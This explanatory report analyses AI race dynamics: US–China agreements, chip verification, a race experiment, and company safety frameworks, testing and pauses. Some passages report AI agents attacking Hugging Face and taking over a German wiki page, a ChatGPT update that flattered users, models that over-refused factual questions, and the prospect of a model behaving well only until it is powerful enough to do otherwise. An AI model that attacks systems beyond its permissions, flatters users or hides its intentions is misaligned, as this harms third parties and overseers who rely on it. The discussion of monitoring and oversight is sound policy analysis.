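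The objection about China is the most serious. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that an American ban on superintelligence would slow innovation and give China an enormous advantage. It notes that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion to reach superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues reply that this argument assumes racing is always in a state's interest. In their model, racing may not be in a state's interest if losing control of the AI is bad enough. But at some levels of danger in the same model, a follower races while a responsible leader waits, so the objection holds if China thinks the danger is moderate.

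Amodei would pursue an understanding with China while keeping export controls. That would preserve American security if the talks failed, but China would have to slow down while behind and stay behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader gets the follower to cooperate by letting it catch up. Germany refused to accept permanent inferiority in the naval talks before 1914, and China has no obvious reason to accept it now. American negotiators may have to choose between keeping the lead and getting an agreement.

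### Chips that could prove restraint

Any such agreement would need verification, a practical obstacle that Roussel and colleagues mention but do not model. Most proposals start with specialised chips, because frontier AI depends on them and they are scarce.

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. A chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign messages from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds would prove that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would make smuggling easier to detect, but it wouldn't show what a chip was doing.

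In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that as well. During a large training run, each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The company would keep a full account of its training, and inspectors would examine a small random sample of chips to see whether the fingerprints matched that account. If a country secretly used 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

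Hardware could also prevent forbidden training directly. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. If each chip could exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of others, it could still run trained models for users but would be much less useful for training a frontier model.

Two governments might even use chips to maintain a balance of power. Suppose every large training run needed a digital permit that expired after a month, and chips accepted a permit only if both governments had signed it. The governments could then allow each side equal computing power for training. If one cheated, the other would stop signing. But a government could also stop signing during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and shut down its rival's AI development. It would be safer to build the limits into the chips from the start and require both signatures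 only to change them.

The United States would give up more than China under equal limits, since by Parrack's estimate it has about nine times as much computing power. It could still use its remaining computing power to serve customers or do safety research. The two governments could agree on unequal limits instead, but China would then be accepting second place again.

Old chips without verification hardware are less of a problem than they seem. If the computing power sold each quarter kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year and every new chip had the hardware, new chips would provide about 84 percent of the world's computing power after two years. But the remaining 16 percent would equal all the computing power that exists today, so a government that kept its old chips outside the agreement could still train models like the current ones.

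Designing the hardware may be harder than distributing it, because it has to withstand tampering by a government that owns the chip and can take it apart in a laboratory. China and the United States would each suspect the other's design of containing a hidden switch, so engineers from both countries would need to inspect the designs and the factories.

Verifying chips would also leave some AI progress undetected. A company that found a better training method could advance within its allowance of computing power, and thousands of AI agents doing research might look much like agents serving customers. Each government would need evaluators inside the other's AI companies to detect such progress, and neither government has publicly offered to let them in.

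## How people and AI companies behave under competitive pressure

Outsiders have no evaluators inside AI companies, so they have to compare what the companies promise with what they visibly do. Researchers can also run small experiments in which ordinary people compete in a simulated race, to test whether rivalry makes them careless, as the formal models predict.

### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online in a game in which each ran a company developing a new technology. Each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and the players split the prize if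 they tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of stopping after each further round, so nobody knew how long the race would be.

A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

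Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the rival always plays safe and the maximum risk is 90 percent. A player who also always plays safe ties and gets 59 points, including the earnings from each round. One unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and yields about 99 points on average. Nine unsafe choices yield only about 12. A player therefore gains by being slightly less careful than the rival but loses heavily by being reckless.

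Fernández Domingos and Han found that groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent behaved almost identically, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at 90 percent. People took more risks in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later. A separate gambling task did not predict how people raced, although the researchers had also predicted that people who liked gambling would take more risks in the race.

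The clearest other pattern among the 338 participants in the main regressions was that players tended to copy their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the rival had just done so. But the link was weaker in the type of analysis planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks, is even weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to make another. The effect of falling behind is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe choices put people ahead,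 so the leaders tend to be those who were already taking risks.

Players were also more likely to play safe after their rival did, so copying can spread caution as well as carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep each other to a slower pace in roughly the same way. But each player's choices influenced the other's throughout the game, so the data can't show how much any single choice caused the next.

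The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a rival than about how AI companies do. The participants were strangers playing for modest stakes, with no customers, regulators or safety staff. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Much of the harm from a catastrophe caused by an AI company would fall on others, so the company may have less reason to be careful than these players did. But a company also has a reputation to lose and can talk to its rivals. The copying result makes it more plausible that one company's shortcuts encourage another's, but a ten-minute game can't show how large that effect would be in an industry.

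### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, which lists dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards that a model with those abilities needs. All three frameworks take account of what rivals do.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a clause under which OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another company develops or releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

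The last condition limits the damage. If every company followed the same rule, two companies could not keep lowering each other's standards, because neither could go below the other. But every company could still drop to the standards of the most careless company with a comparable model, and those could be very low if that company had no framework at all.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models that people might misuse. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google DeepMind may also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches what others use for similar models, whereas OpenAI has to keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

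If five equally capable models all had weak safeguards, a criminal could use any of them, so a company that fixed only its own would hardly make the public safer. Each company could truthfully say that it contributed little to the risk, even though the total risk remained large. Google DeepMind recognised this kind of problem in 2025, when it called security against theft a collective-action problem.

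Anthropic originally made the strongest promise. Its first framework, from September 2023, committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 it added in a footnote that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, so companies may copy one another's exceptions as well as their precautions.

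Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and no longer promises to meet its highest standards even if competitors don't. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. First, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Second, if all competitors with such models can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic will delay until it matches them.

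Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but does not commit to it. The leading American companies' models were within about two months of one another in May, so the promise that depends on a significant lead may rarely apply.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with competition: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the planned safeguards were beyond any single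 company. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A company that drops a promise before it becomes hard to keep gives its rivals less reason to trust the next one, and agreements to slow down depend on that trust. Anthropic may still be right that pausing alone would achieve little.

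### Testing, spending and a pause

Evidence about how long companies test their models is patchy. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given some testers only days. The Decoder also mentioned reports that year of much shorter safety reviews.

A company can shorten its testing period without doing less testing. When OpenAI updated its framework that April, it said it was improving models more often and had built automated tests to keep up, alongside slower expert reviews. Automated tests can check more in a day than a team of people, but they may miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

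Anthropic had promised a full round of safety evaluations every three months, and finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed work, according to its review of its first year under the framework. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also allowed more development between them.

Companies seldom disclose what they spend on safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

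After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. If those models took up half of the company's chips, monitoring would need another 10 percent. A rival that did without it could use those chips for something else, so precautions of this kind put a company at a competitive disadvantage.

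OpenAI also accepted delays. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety. The framework had some influence on these decisions, because early tests suggested that a new model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, at which OpenAI had promised to add safeguards during development.

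OpenAI's two-week pause is good evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down during a race without waiting for its rivals. But the pause was short, and OpenAI acted only after an attack had embarrassed it and shown that its security was inadequate, so the pause is weak evidence of how the company would treat a danger that has not yet hurt anybody.

The episode also shows that AI capabilities can advance faster than a company's preparations for them. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that level, and the company required stronger safeguards for the model's release.

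OpenAI's account of its failures was incomplete, too. Around the start of September, evidence emerged that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, an incident the company had not disclosed (Fortune, 2026).

### Signs of a race to the top

Competition could also improve safety if companies copied one another's precautions or won customers by being more reliable. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, hoping to encourage others to do the same. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but no Chinese developers.

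Safety frameworks spread for reasons besides rivalry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish them, and Californian and European rules have since begun to require them. Companies also give up much less by publishing a framework than by delaying a model. The filters that some other companies now use to block help with biological weapons are better evidence of copying, since they are much like Anthropic's own.

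Newer versions of companies' safety frameworks are stricter in some respects. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 version as an improvement because it covers lower levels of danger and raises a security standard. But Google DeepMind still mostly judges for itself whether it has complied.

Independent ratings improved during 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index:

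| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |

Most companies' grades improved over the period, although competition was intense throughout. That counts against the idea that racing makes every kind of safety effort collapse. However, the institute changed its criteria between editions, and the grades depend partly on how much companies publish. In both 2025 editions, no company scored above a D for its plans to control extremely capable AI. Companies therefore improved least in the area most important to premise 4, that safety work keeps pace.

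Pressure from customers can make AI companies less careful or more careful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt something was off, but that it went ahead because early users seemed to like the update. It withdrew the update within days, after public complaints. OpenAI probably made this mistake partly because it was competing for users' approval, and corrected it quickly partly because it feared losing them.

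Businesses have stronger reasons than casual users to pay for reliability, since an AI agent that deletes files or leaks secrets costs them money. This gives AI companies a motive to make agents follow instructions and stay within their permissions, which also helps with alignment. But customers can reward only the behavior they notice, so they would also reward a model that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

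A company's rivals may notice faults in its models that it misses. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with dangerous requests, while OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure. A company has good reason to look for a competitor's faults, as Duettmann's argument for many developers would suggest. It has less reason to share a method for fixing them, and both companies had to agree to the tests.

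Developers of open-weight models can't adopt every precaution that other developers take, because they can't monitor or switch off the copies that other people run. One of the few precautions they can take is to remove dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data. Doing so may lower a model's test scores, so a developer has to be willing to look worse than its rivals.

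Suppose a company's current model scores 40 percent on a hacking test and its next one would score 80, but removing such material lowers that to 70. The company has given up a quarter of the improvement, yet the new model is still much better at hacking than the old one. Companies can take more precautions with every model and still release increasingly dangerous ones, so a growing list of safeguards does not by itself mean that safety is keeping pace.

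### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading one another's reasons. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush AI into use to gain an advantage, making them more likely to release unsafe systems.

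The experts who assessed competitive dynamics rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5. This put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments continued their existing practices, and a 7 percent chance with practical, cost-effective precautions. The same precautions lowered the estimate for dangerous capabilities proportionally less, from 21.5 to 12 percent. The experts therefore seem to think competition is dangerous but more manageable than some other risks.

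The definition of a catastrophe is broad enough to include a financial loss of more than $100 billion, as well as more than a million deaths. That sum is about a tenth of what the world now invests in AI each year, so a crash in AI investment could qualify. Saeri and colleagues also left the precautions vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. When all the experts, not just those who knew the subject, chose the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five most common answers.

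Many of the experts cited race pressure and the advantage of going first as reasons the worst risks are hard to reduce. Their opinions are informed but probably draw on the same models and public conduct as everyone else's, so they add little independent evidence that competition causes carelessness.

### Why competition is hard to isolate

Nobody can compare these companies with a monopolist that developed similar AI alone. Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could have included players without a rival, but every player had one, and only the size of the risk differed between groups. It therefore can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition and how much to the higher earnings from each unsafe choice.

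Google provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because it held back its chatbot until ChatGPT succeeded. Pressure from a rival very likely made Google less cautious. But ChatGPT had also shown that the public would tolerate mistakes, which might have led Google to release its chatbot even if OpenAI had then gone out of business.

AI changed while companies were rewriting their policies. Fortune reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agent effort for every day of human work. More capable models need stronger safeguards whether or not the company has rivals. Such models also make more money, which gives even a monopolist a reason to hurry. Anthropic's new framework could reflect competition, better knowledge of what its tests can show, a less sympathetic government, or all of these.

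OpenAI's two-week pause is just as hard to interpret. A company without rivals might have paused for months, but it might also have faced less pressure to explain itself, because critics would have had no other company to compare it with.

Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how long they tested each model and whether a competitor's announcement changed the schedule. If tests became shorter in the weeks after a rival's release and longer again when rivals released nothing, competition would be the most likely cause, because AI capability does not rise and fall that way.
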